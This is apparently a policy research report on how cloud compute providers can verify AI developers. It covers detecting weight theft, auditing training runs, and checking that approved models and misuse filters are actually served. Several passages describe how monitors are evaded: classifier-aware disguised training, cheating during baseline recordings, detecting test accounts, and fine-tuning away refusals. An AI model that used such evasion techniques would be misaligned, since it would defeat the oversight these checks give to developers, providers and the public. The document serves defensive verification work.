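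The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information that an intruder could leak to less than 0.5%, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. For the service in the example above, a theft that would have taken three days would take about 19 months, by which time the stolen model might be out of date. Checking an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the checker can process the whole answer at once.

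The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%) and its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the checker examined every token from a service that sends 4 megabytes, or roughly a million tokens, a second, it would wrongly flag up to 10,000 tokens a second at the higher rate and 100 at the lower. No security team could investigate even 100 flags a second individually, so the flags are useful only if they are combined sensibly.

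Rinberg and colleagues left that step to each company. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most serious class. On honest traffic, this rule raised a false alarm within 250 answers in at least 98% of test runs.

Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1, rises after an answer with a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and falls after an answer without one. An alarm sounds if it reaches 200. They set the step sizes so that the score does not tend to grow on honest traffic. A theorem then guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 200 on such traffic is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Another 0.5% allows for error in measuring the normal rate of mismatches. The total risk of a false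 alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, model and software remain similar to those used to set it up.

In tests on four models, the method caught all 1,000 simulated leaks per model by an intruder with limited inside knowledge, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It missed some slower leaks by a better-informed intruder. One of those leaked about 0.03 bits per token, a rate at which the example service would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte. An intruder probably couldn't steal a model at that rate but could steal a password.

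Nobody has published results for a model of frontier size. Both methods also assume that the checking server can be trusted and that the intruder cannot take the weights out another way, such as on a stolen disk. Rinberg and colleagues say that their system cannot protect weights on its own.

### Why the provider should not audit alone

The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, along with users' prompts. If the cloud company ran the server, the developer would have to hand over what the check is supposed to protect. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes attacks through suppliers and vendors. A cloud company is both, and its technicians work beside the machines.

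A dishonest employee of the provider could copy the weights and then delete the record of the transfer. To guard against this, an auditor independent of both companies should compare the developer's count of the data its service sent with the provider's count of the data that crossed the network. In the example, the service sends about 346 gigabytes a day. If the provider's network recorded 400 gigabytes, after allowing for the usual overhead, the auditor would ask both companies to explain the other 54.

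## Experiments in verifying a training run

A cloud company already keeps the records it needs to estimate the size of a customer's training run. It needs the customer's cooperation to learn what data went into the run, and a way to check what the customer reports. Researchers have tested several such checks since 2023, mostly on small models.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $138 million. In a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the provider assumes 40% efficiency, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip:

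32,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The provider measures the number of chips and the hours, but it guesses the efficiency. At 20% efficiency the total would be half as large, and at 100% it would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with power draw, traffic between servers and, where the provider can read them, the chips' own counters. The result is still an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have used some of the operations on failed experiments.

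If the developer splits the run evenly over four clouds, each provides 8,000 chips and about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 100% efficiency, each cloud's share would be 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26.

Heim and colleagues recommend watching the rate of computing as well as the total. This would catch a developer that rented all 32,000 chips from one cloud for three weeks and then moved the partly trained model to the next. A developer that used all four clouds at once would still go undetected, because each provider would see only a quarter of the rate.

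Training one model across several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and send occasional updates. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a run of more than 10^25 FLOP is possible with at most 16 H100s' worth of chips at each site and under 40 megabits a second of traffic, less than many home connections can carry. At 40% efficiency, a 90-day run of that size would take about 200 sites. The developer can also encrypt the traffic and route it through intermediaries, so a provider monitoring its network may not notice the run.

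To catch a training run split across providers, someone has to add up the chip-hours each customer used at all of them. Each provider could report its largest customers' chip-hours to a government office or an auditor. The total would be only as reliable as the identity checks, since a developer using four front companies would look like four customers.

### Telling training from serving

A customer could also use 32,000 chips to serve a finished model to the public. Training and serving both start with a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training then runs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as serving.

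Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier used half a minute of data at a time and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

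It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training, so a chip that served users all day would produce about 88 false flags. A provider should therefore look for a pattern over many hours before questioning a customer.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing a little training into a stream of ordinary answers. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% against a family it had not seen before. It did worst against an evader who had studied its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87%. One such evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguises that used several chips together. This is encouraging for large runs, though the largest test used eight chips.

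An ordinary cloud tenant cannot alter these readings if the provider takes them from the host machine, but anyone who controls all the server's software can forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the chip's power cable. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise being tested caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise alternated between training a small add-on to the model and producing decoy answers, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%.

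These classifiers learn what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the GPUs' supply current during the customer's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of hidden training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

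The customer can defeat this method by cheating while the inspector makes the reference recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no alarm. An inspector must therefore ensure that the customer cannot train during the recording. Kimpson tested one chip running a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

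A meter on a whole building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. The chips in a large run compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between updates and hid 73% of five-minute windows, but only 13% of disguised runs escaped detection for a whole day.

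In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If the same held for the 32,000-chip run, hiding it would cost about $128 million more. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and some legitimate work has a similar rhythm and would trigger false alarms.

Network traffic could provide another check, though the two proposals described here are still designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose tamper-evident taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that timestamps and fingerprints everything crossing a cluster's boundary, so that the customer can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic.

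A provider could also make large-scale training impractical on machines it rents out for serving models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's answers but not the much larger exchanges of data that ordinary large-scale training needs. A customer could still train a small model within one group.

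The distinction between training and serving may become less useful. Ansari warns that the two may come to look alike, and that models can gain ability from extra computing while they answer. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model improves by attempting problems and having its attempts scored, and generating those attempts is the same kind of work as serving.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

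Power and traffic readings do not reveal what a model learned from. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for an inspector to check a developer's own record of a large run. The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. In outline:

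1. Before training, the developer commits to its data and settings by having the chips log a hash of them.
2. At random moments during training, a chip's firmware briefly pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy.
3. The developer keeps a training record containing the data in order, the settings, the random seed and full copies of the weights from along the way, called checkpoints.
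4. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks them for tampering and reads their hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the record of the run that it came from.
6. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

The last step catches a developer that recorded false data, because training on that data from one checkpoint would not produce the next. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and 50 are false. An inspector who re-runs 60 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60), using about 6% of the original run's compute. If only one segment is false, the chance is 6%. Sampling therefore works well when a developer lied about much of a run, but it would probably miss a single dangerous file.

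The chips' hashes also prevent the developer from substituting an accurate record of some harmless run, because the record has to reproduce the weights that were on the chip at a moment the developer could not predict.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, so an inspector can catch it with few inspections. Shavit calculated that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

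The hardware requirements are demanding. The chips must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and refuse to revert to older versions. The firmware must be able to interrupt the chip, find the weights in its memory and sign a report. Shavit assumed that a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat these protections but would leave marks, so inspectors have to examine the chips. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary features.

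A cloud company would have an easier job than a government, because it owns the chips and knows who rents them. But the scheme was only an early design on paper, and Shavit listed a reliable test for false records among its unsolved problems.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on that problem. Re-running segments is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper test that an inspector could apply to the whole record. They used the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so they defined:

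memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen passages − loss on this passage

If the record is true, the score for a passage should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then slowly fall. The inspector can test this on 1% of the data just by running the model at each checkpoint.

To make it harder to invent a dataset after training, they also required the developer to calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in the dataset would change both, and the checkpoints would no longer match the new order.

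The method was tested mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints from models with up to a billion. It detected records that spliced two runs together, records with invented checkpoints, and records that listed data not used in training, even when that data made up only 5% of a segment. The new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

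Secretly added data matters more for misuse, but the memorisation test cannot detect it, because an inspector cannot test for a passage that nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment, the test found nothing unusual. However, the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Their method also misses backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, which a developer can insert with very little data. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist before training starts.

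### Exact replay and signed records

The rounding differences that complicate checks on a model's answers also affect training. An inspector who repeats a segment of the training run will get slightly different weights, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that this can happen even on the same hardware. The inspector therefore has to accept a near match, so a small change to the data could go undetected.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this margin. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every addition, every random choice and every piece of data. Anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same result, so a mismatch cannot be rounding error.

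An inspector still has to replay the right step, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to cover the whole run between them. Gensyn made this possible by publishing the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, which a commercial developer is unlikely to do.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer more privacy. At every update, their software records fingerprints of the weights and the data in a signed log, and it replays randomly chosen updates. An outsider can check whether the developer trained on a particular text, which is close to what a provider would need for a condition about a listed dataset. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the software increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. At the same rate, it would add up to $26 million to the cost of the 32,000-chip run.

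The faster version of Liu and Sharma's system depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the log. They assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machine and has months to try. Comparing fingerprints would also miss a reworded copy of a banned text.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Using one would avoid both the disguised program and the need to show anyone the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses such proofs for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Speed is the obstacle for full training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each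 update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, and a full run needs many thousands of updates.

### Who could re-run a secret training run

A frontier developer will not give its data, code and checkpoints to a cloud company that sells competing models. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have examined, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of its record, then loads the real files onto the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports a pass or a fail.

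Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they are thinking of rival states. A cloud company and a developer in the same country could hire an auditor that both accept and either could sue for leaking secrets. The auditor's cluster would have to be fairly large. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 200 H100s for that memory alone. Re-running 1% of the 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 320 chips for 90 days and cost about $1.4 million, not counting the auditor's staff.

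Choi and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer chips. The inspector picks a segment, and the developer re-runs it on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The inspector then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and they repeat the process until a segment is short enough for the inspector to re-run. This saves computing time, but the inspector still needs enough memory to hold the model.

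Re-running would also help the provider count operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a site's power draw. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can re-run the declared work.

### From the training record to misuse

A provider could reasonably require developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP and audit those reports. It could also forbid training on a listed dataset, such as a collection of software exploits. A verified record of a run would be good evidence that the developer had not used exact copies of the listed files in it. The model might still have learned the same techniques from textbooks or from another model's answers.

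The record cannot establish that the finished model refuses harmful requests. It may show that the developer trained the model on thousands of examples of refusals, but a model can learn from these examples and still answer a harmful request when a user rewords it, so somebody has to test the model itself. The trusted cluster would be a good place to test it, because the inspector could confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the recorded run produced. Otherwise a developer could submit a more cautious model for the test.

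Even then, the developer could remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. If this took 64 chips one day, it would use about one 45,000th of the computing in the original run. Shavit's inspections would almost certainly miss it, and Shavit says the scheme does not cover training on that scale.

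## Experiments in verifying which model and filters are being served

A cloud company can't determine from a verified training record which model the developer later offers to the public, or whether that model is served with a filter. Suppose a developer renting 10,000 chips tells the company that every request passes through a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company has promised not to read its customers' data, and may have built its machines so that it can't.

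The developer claims that the filter exists, runs on all traffic, and works. It could have a good filter but switch it off for one large client, or run a useless one on every request. The compute provider can check these claims in three ways without reading users' requests. It can rely on attestation by the hardware, have an independent checker re-run a sample of requests, or send test requests as an ordinary customer. Attestation and re-running can show which filter ran, but finding out whether it works requires trying to get harmful requests past it.

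On a managed model platform the cloud company can monitor requests itself, so these methods matter most for rented machines.

### From the chip's key to the filter

Attestation compares measurements signed by a chip with approved values. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the main processor on a server with Blackwell chips measures the software that a protected machine loads, and the AI chip signs a report on its own state with a key that NVIDIA fused into it at the factory. If the measurements match, the owner of secrets such as the key that decrypts the model's weights can release them to the machine.

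The measured software can include a misuse filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts an open-source filter inside a small outer program that handles everything going in and out of an AI agent. The hardware measures the outer program before the developer loads the agent, which stays secret. For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer. Anyone can calculate the expected measurement from the outer program's public code and compare it with the signed one.

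In a test on AWS, verification caught all 10 changes to a line of the filter's code, all 100 changes to a byte of the signed report, and all 100 changes to the text of the answer. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than on an unprotected machine, and each signature added a tenth of a second.

A frontier developer would not want to publish its filter, because attackers would study it. An auditor could instead read the code in private, build the program, and tell the compute provider which measurement to expect. Any change to the program produces a new measurement, so the auditor would have to approve every update. Developers need to change their filters quickly when someone finds a way past them, so a contract would have to allow urgent fixes that the auditor reviews afterwards.

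*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a test result to the chain. The developer loads its encrypted model into a protected area and the auditor loads its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs the score along with hashes of the model and the test. Later, a protected machine serves the model only if its hash matches the signed one, and signs each answer with a reference to the score. This would stop a developer from submitting a cautious model for testing and then serving a different one.

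The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected CPU cores and $0.12 on a GPU.

Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which reduces performance far less, though measurements of the loss differ. NVIDIA reports that its B300 chips lose between 1% and 7.5% of their throughput in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a loss of 13–27% on the B300.

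Software explains much of the disagreement. Yin and Wang found that the GPU calculates about as fast in protected mode as outside it, but each transfer of data from the main processor takes about a third of a millisecond to set up, regardless of its size. Ordinary serving software makes many small transfers. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their tests. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day, so a 5% loss would cost $24,000 a day and a 27% loss about $130,000.

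Some companies already sell or run services of this kind, mainly to assure customers that nobody reads their prompts. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests from Apple devices, was expanding onto Google's machines, with protection from Intel and NVIDIA hardware. For another service, Google lets customers have Intel check the attestation instead of Google, which is useful when the cloud company has an interest in the result. The Canadian developer Cohere added similar protection to its Model Vault in September. It plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A filter could run inside such a service without any person seeing the prompts, so a privacy promise does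 not rule out filtering.

### What attestation can miss

A valid signature is only useful if someone has examined the software it refers to. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that outsiders have difficulty verifying Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and Google offers no copy of the program to inspect. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the research firm Pattern Labs, presents a design for protecting both users' data and the model. *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without software that anyone could deploy.

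Approved software can also let the operator log in to the machine. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of ratings of private AI services, found that the startup script for one group of models did this. The script was part of the measured software, so the attestation would pass. An operator with that access might be able to turn off a filter after the software has been measured and started.

Researchers at Daniel Kang's lab audited six attested AI services and found nine recurring kinds of failure. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that in some cases verification passed even though the service was running the wrong model, or without evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. Kang's group has since proved mathematically that the software serving a small model answers only from the current request and the approved weights. The same approach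 could in principle prove that no answer leaves the machine without passing the filter. The model in the existing proof has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the filter was a language model running on another company's computers. The attestation showed that the outer program had requested a verdict, but the user had to trust the other company to run the right filter. A compute provider should therefore require the developer to run the filter inside the attested machines.

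Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the protections on some of this hardware. Intel and AMD have replied that such attacks generally fall outside what they designed the protections to stop, though AMD has issued firmware fixes for one of them. When a developer rents servers, only the compute provider has physical access, so the developer would have trouble forging a report this way. A chip vendor that sold the machines to the developer could rely on the report much less.

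Attestation also has limited hardware coverage. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers support protected groups of up to eight chips, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending this to a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin generation. Yin and Wang found that the attestation does not cover the switch that links the chips in a B300 server. This gap matters more to the developer than to the compute provider, because the provider operates the switch. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, the chips those companies design for their own clouds.

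To check that the filter runs on all the traffic, the compute provider can compare the attestations with its own records. If it rents out 10,000 chips and 9,000 attest that they are running the approved software, the developer has to explain the other 1,000. Those chips may be training a new model or serving a client without a filter. Power readings could help distinguish the two, but some training now consists largely of generating answers, so its power use can resemble that of serving. The developer may also have good reasons to run an unfiltered model, such as testing its weaknesses, so the contract would need to list permitted exceptions and limit the number of chips used for them.

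Attestation does not show whether a filter works, because the hardware signs its reports in the same way however many unsafe examples the filter catches. Jin and colleagues attested Llama Guard 3, which caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the signature as proof of safety, since a malicious developer can also search an open-source filter for weaknesses.

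### Re-running a sample of requests

Rinberg and colleagues looked for stolen weights by re-running a random sample of past requests. The same method can show whether the developer served the model it promised. Many filters are also models, so the checker can re-run them too. If the log records a danger score of 0.1 for a request and the approved filter gives it 0.9, the developer either used a different filter or altered the log.

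As with training records, an independent auditor would have to run this check on an isolated cluster, because whoever runs it normally needs the weights, the full text of the request and the random seed. Users would also have to accept that an auditor's machine might process their requests.

Rounding makes runs differ here too, even when the provider is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with random sampling turned off. The checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

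*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. For every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. In tests on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model and every added instruction, including a short one to praise tacos, and raised no false alarms on different GPUs.

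It has two weaknesses that matter for misuse. Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the prompt are much harder to detect, and slight fine-tuning may be enough to remove a model's refusals. The record also doesn't show where the text came from. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could produce the answer some other way, then run the approved model over the finished text to create a matching record.

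The paper's main method closes that gap by using the seed. With the same seed, more than 98% of the checker's tokens match the server's exactly, so the server has little freedom to substitute other text. The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and scored the detectors at a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The method almost always detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, while subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the server and the checker used different GPUs, the basic version had trouble detecting the smallest changes to the largest model.

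A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected it. They also mention companies whose versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in their use of tools.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the checker can require an exact match. On NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results when Cankaya fixed the chip type, the exact weights, the software, the division of work between chips and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.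 With the conditions recorded, Cankaya could reproduce a small model's calculations exactly in software on an ordinary processor.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input differed from the first. It attributes the differences to the order in which the GPU carried out its arithmetic, and leaves identifying the responsible routine to later work.

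As with inspections of servers, the auditor can work from a random sample. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 conversations a day would take about 30 server processors, allowing for a tenfold slowdown from reproducing the rounding. The sample size does not depend on how many requests the developer serves, so checking takes little computing relative to what a large service uses.

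Harmful requests are rare, so a sample that size would probably include few or none. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, 3,200 random requests have about a 3% chance of including one. The auditor needs to check harmful requests because a model that no longer refuses them may still answer ordinary questions much as before. The auditor could run the approved filter over a far larger sample and re-run in full only the requests it flags.

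The log also has to be complete. A developer that served one client without a filter would leave that client's requests out, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the rest. To detect the omission, the auditor could compare the amount of data in the log with the traffic on the landlord's network, as it might to detect weight theft. It could easily miss a small client, whose traffic would fall within the comparison's normal error.

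Cryptographic proofs could let the developer avoid sharing its weights. The largest run in *Seal, Then Sample* took about 13.9 hours for a single inference, though a checker without the weights could verify the proof in 46 seconds. Song's newer system took about seven and a half minutes on a GPU to make a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. However, at that system's default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The proof also does not cover a separate filter model unless the developer commits to that model in advance. Whoever checks the proof needs the request and the answer, so users or an auditor would have to do the checking.

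### Sending test requests

Without access to weights or logs, the compute provider can still test the service by opening an account and requesting things that the filter should block. This is the only one of the three methods that directly measures how well the live service refuses.

Suppose the landlord sends n harmful requests and the service refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

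highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A service that passes 300 tests without a failure could still be answering 1% of the requests it should refuse, and one that passes 3,000 could still be answering 0.1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 different wordings against a service with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to notice and block people who keep trying.

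The calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. If the compute provider takes 300 prompts from a published list, the developer may have built the filter with that list in mind. Real attackers also look for the wording that works best. Skilled testers who spend a week trying to defeat the filter would provide better evidence about such attackers, although their failure could not be expressed as a percentage.

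A refusal may come from the model itself, so it does not show that a filter exists. Makers of antivirus software have long agreed to detect a particular harmless file so that customers can check that their protection is on. A developer and compute provider could similarly agree on a harmless phrase that only the filter blocks. If the phrase gets through on one account, the filter is off for that account. If the service blocks it, that shows only that the service checks for the phrase, which a single line of code could do without any other filtering.

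The developer might also recognise the tester. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a developer could similarly apply a stricter filter to accounts that the compute provider pays for. To make this harder, the provider should hire an outside firm that uses many accounts and mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones. The contract should permit the tests in advance, because they would otherwise break the developer's terms of use, but it should not identify the accounts.

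Other researchers have used test requests to detect a change of model. *KBF* (2026) describes ordinary-looking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which one model tends to get right and another wrong. These questions exposed all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. By the same arithmetic as above, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) detected a service that sent 10% of its requests to another model, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. Their method met its false alarm target on all 26 honest services tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that a service diverts.

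Such a method could reveal that a developer sends some requests to a cheaper or less safe model. But it would estimate the share of requests sent there only for the tester's own accounts, so it would miss a developer that switched off the filter for one other client. A compute provider needs attestation or a complete log to detect that.

The contract should not demand a perfect filter. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic filter on the programs an AI agent may run can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. A filter could catch every dangerous program by blocking everything, but then nobody would pay for the service. The proof does not rule out a filter that works well enough in practice, so a compute provider could set a maximum failure rate on agreed tests and a limit on how many harmless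 requests the filter may block.

### Traffic on other machines

A developer could pass every check while running an unfiltered copy of the model for one client at another cloud company. The compute provider receives attestations only from its own machines. The auditor re-runs requests from a log that omits the client, and the provider's network records don't reveal the omission because the traffic never crossed its network. A tester cannot reach the copy without the client's login.

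A milder problem is that a test request sent through Claude's public service could go to any of the cloud companies Anthropic uses, so SpaceX could not tell from a failed test whether its own machines were involved.

The developer could give one auditor access to its attestations and logs at every provider, and each provider could tell the auditor how many chips the developer rents. This would cover the copy at the other cloud company if the developer rents there under its own name, but not machines that the developer owns or rents through a front company.

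Encrypting the weights would not solve this either, because the developer trained the model and could have kept an unencrypted copy, which it can run anywhere without the key. Encryption would stop a thief who copied the encrypted file if an auditor held the key and released it only to machines that attest to the approved filter.

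## Monitoring and identifying the users of a hosted model: Claude Fable 5

A provider that only rents out hardware needs signed reports, re-run samples or test accounts to find out whether a developer's filter is on, but a cloud company that operates the model's endpoint can check its own settings. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon's software receives every request, so Amazon can check whether logging is on, whether a request went through a filter, and which account sent it. A managed model platform is therefore the easiest place to enforce a monitoring condition.

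The operator can also enforce a condition more precisely than a provider that only rents out hardware, because it can withdraw one model and leave the rest of a customer's account alone. In June 2026 a US export control directive interrupted access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, without requiring anyone to close an account. When the interruption ended, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

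### Which company operates the endpoint

Anthropic sells Fable directly and through three clouds, under names that are easy to confuse. For each route, Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the data processor, the company that handles prompts and answers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports who operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's newest monitoring scheme. The last column of the table rates how much the cloud company knows as a result.

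| Route | Data processor | Operator of the new scheme | Cloud company's evidence that monitoring is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Measured |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google | Measured |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Declared |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Declared |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not yet available | Declared |

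A bank that buys Claude "on AWS" may be using Amazon's endpoint or Anthropic's. If it is using Anthropic's, Amazon knows little about the monitoring. Microsoft is in a similar position, though it may see whether a customer has turned retention on, since customers set this for each Azure subscription.

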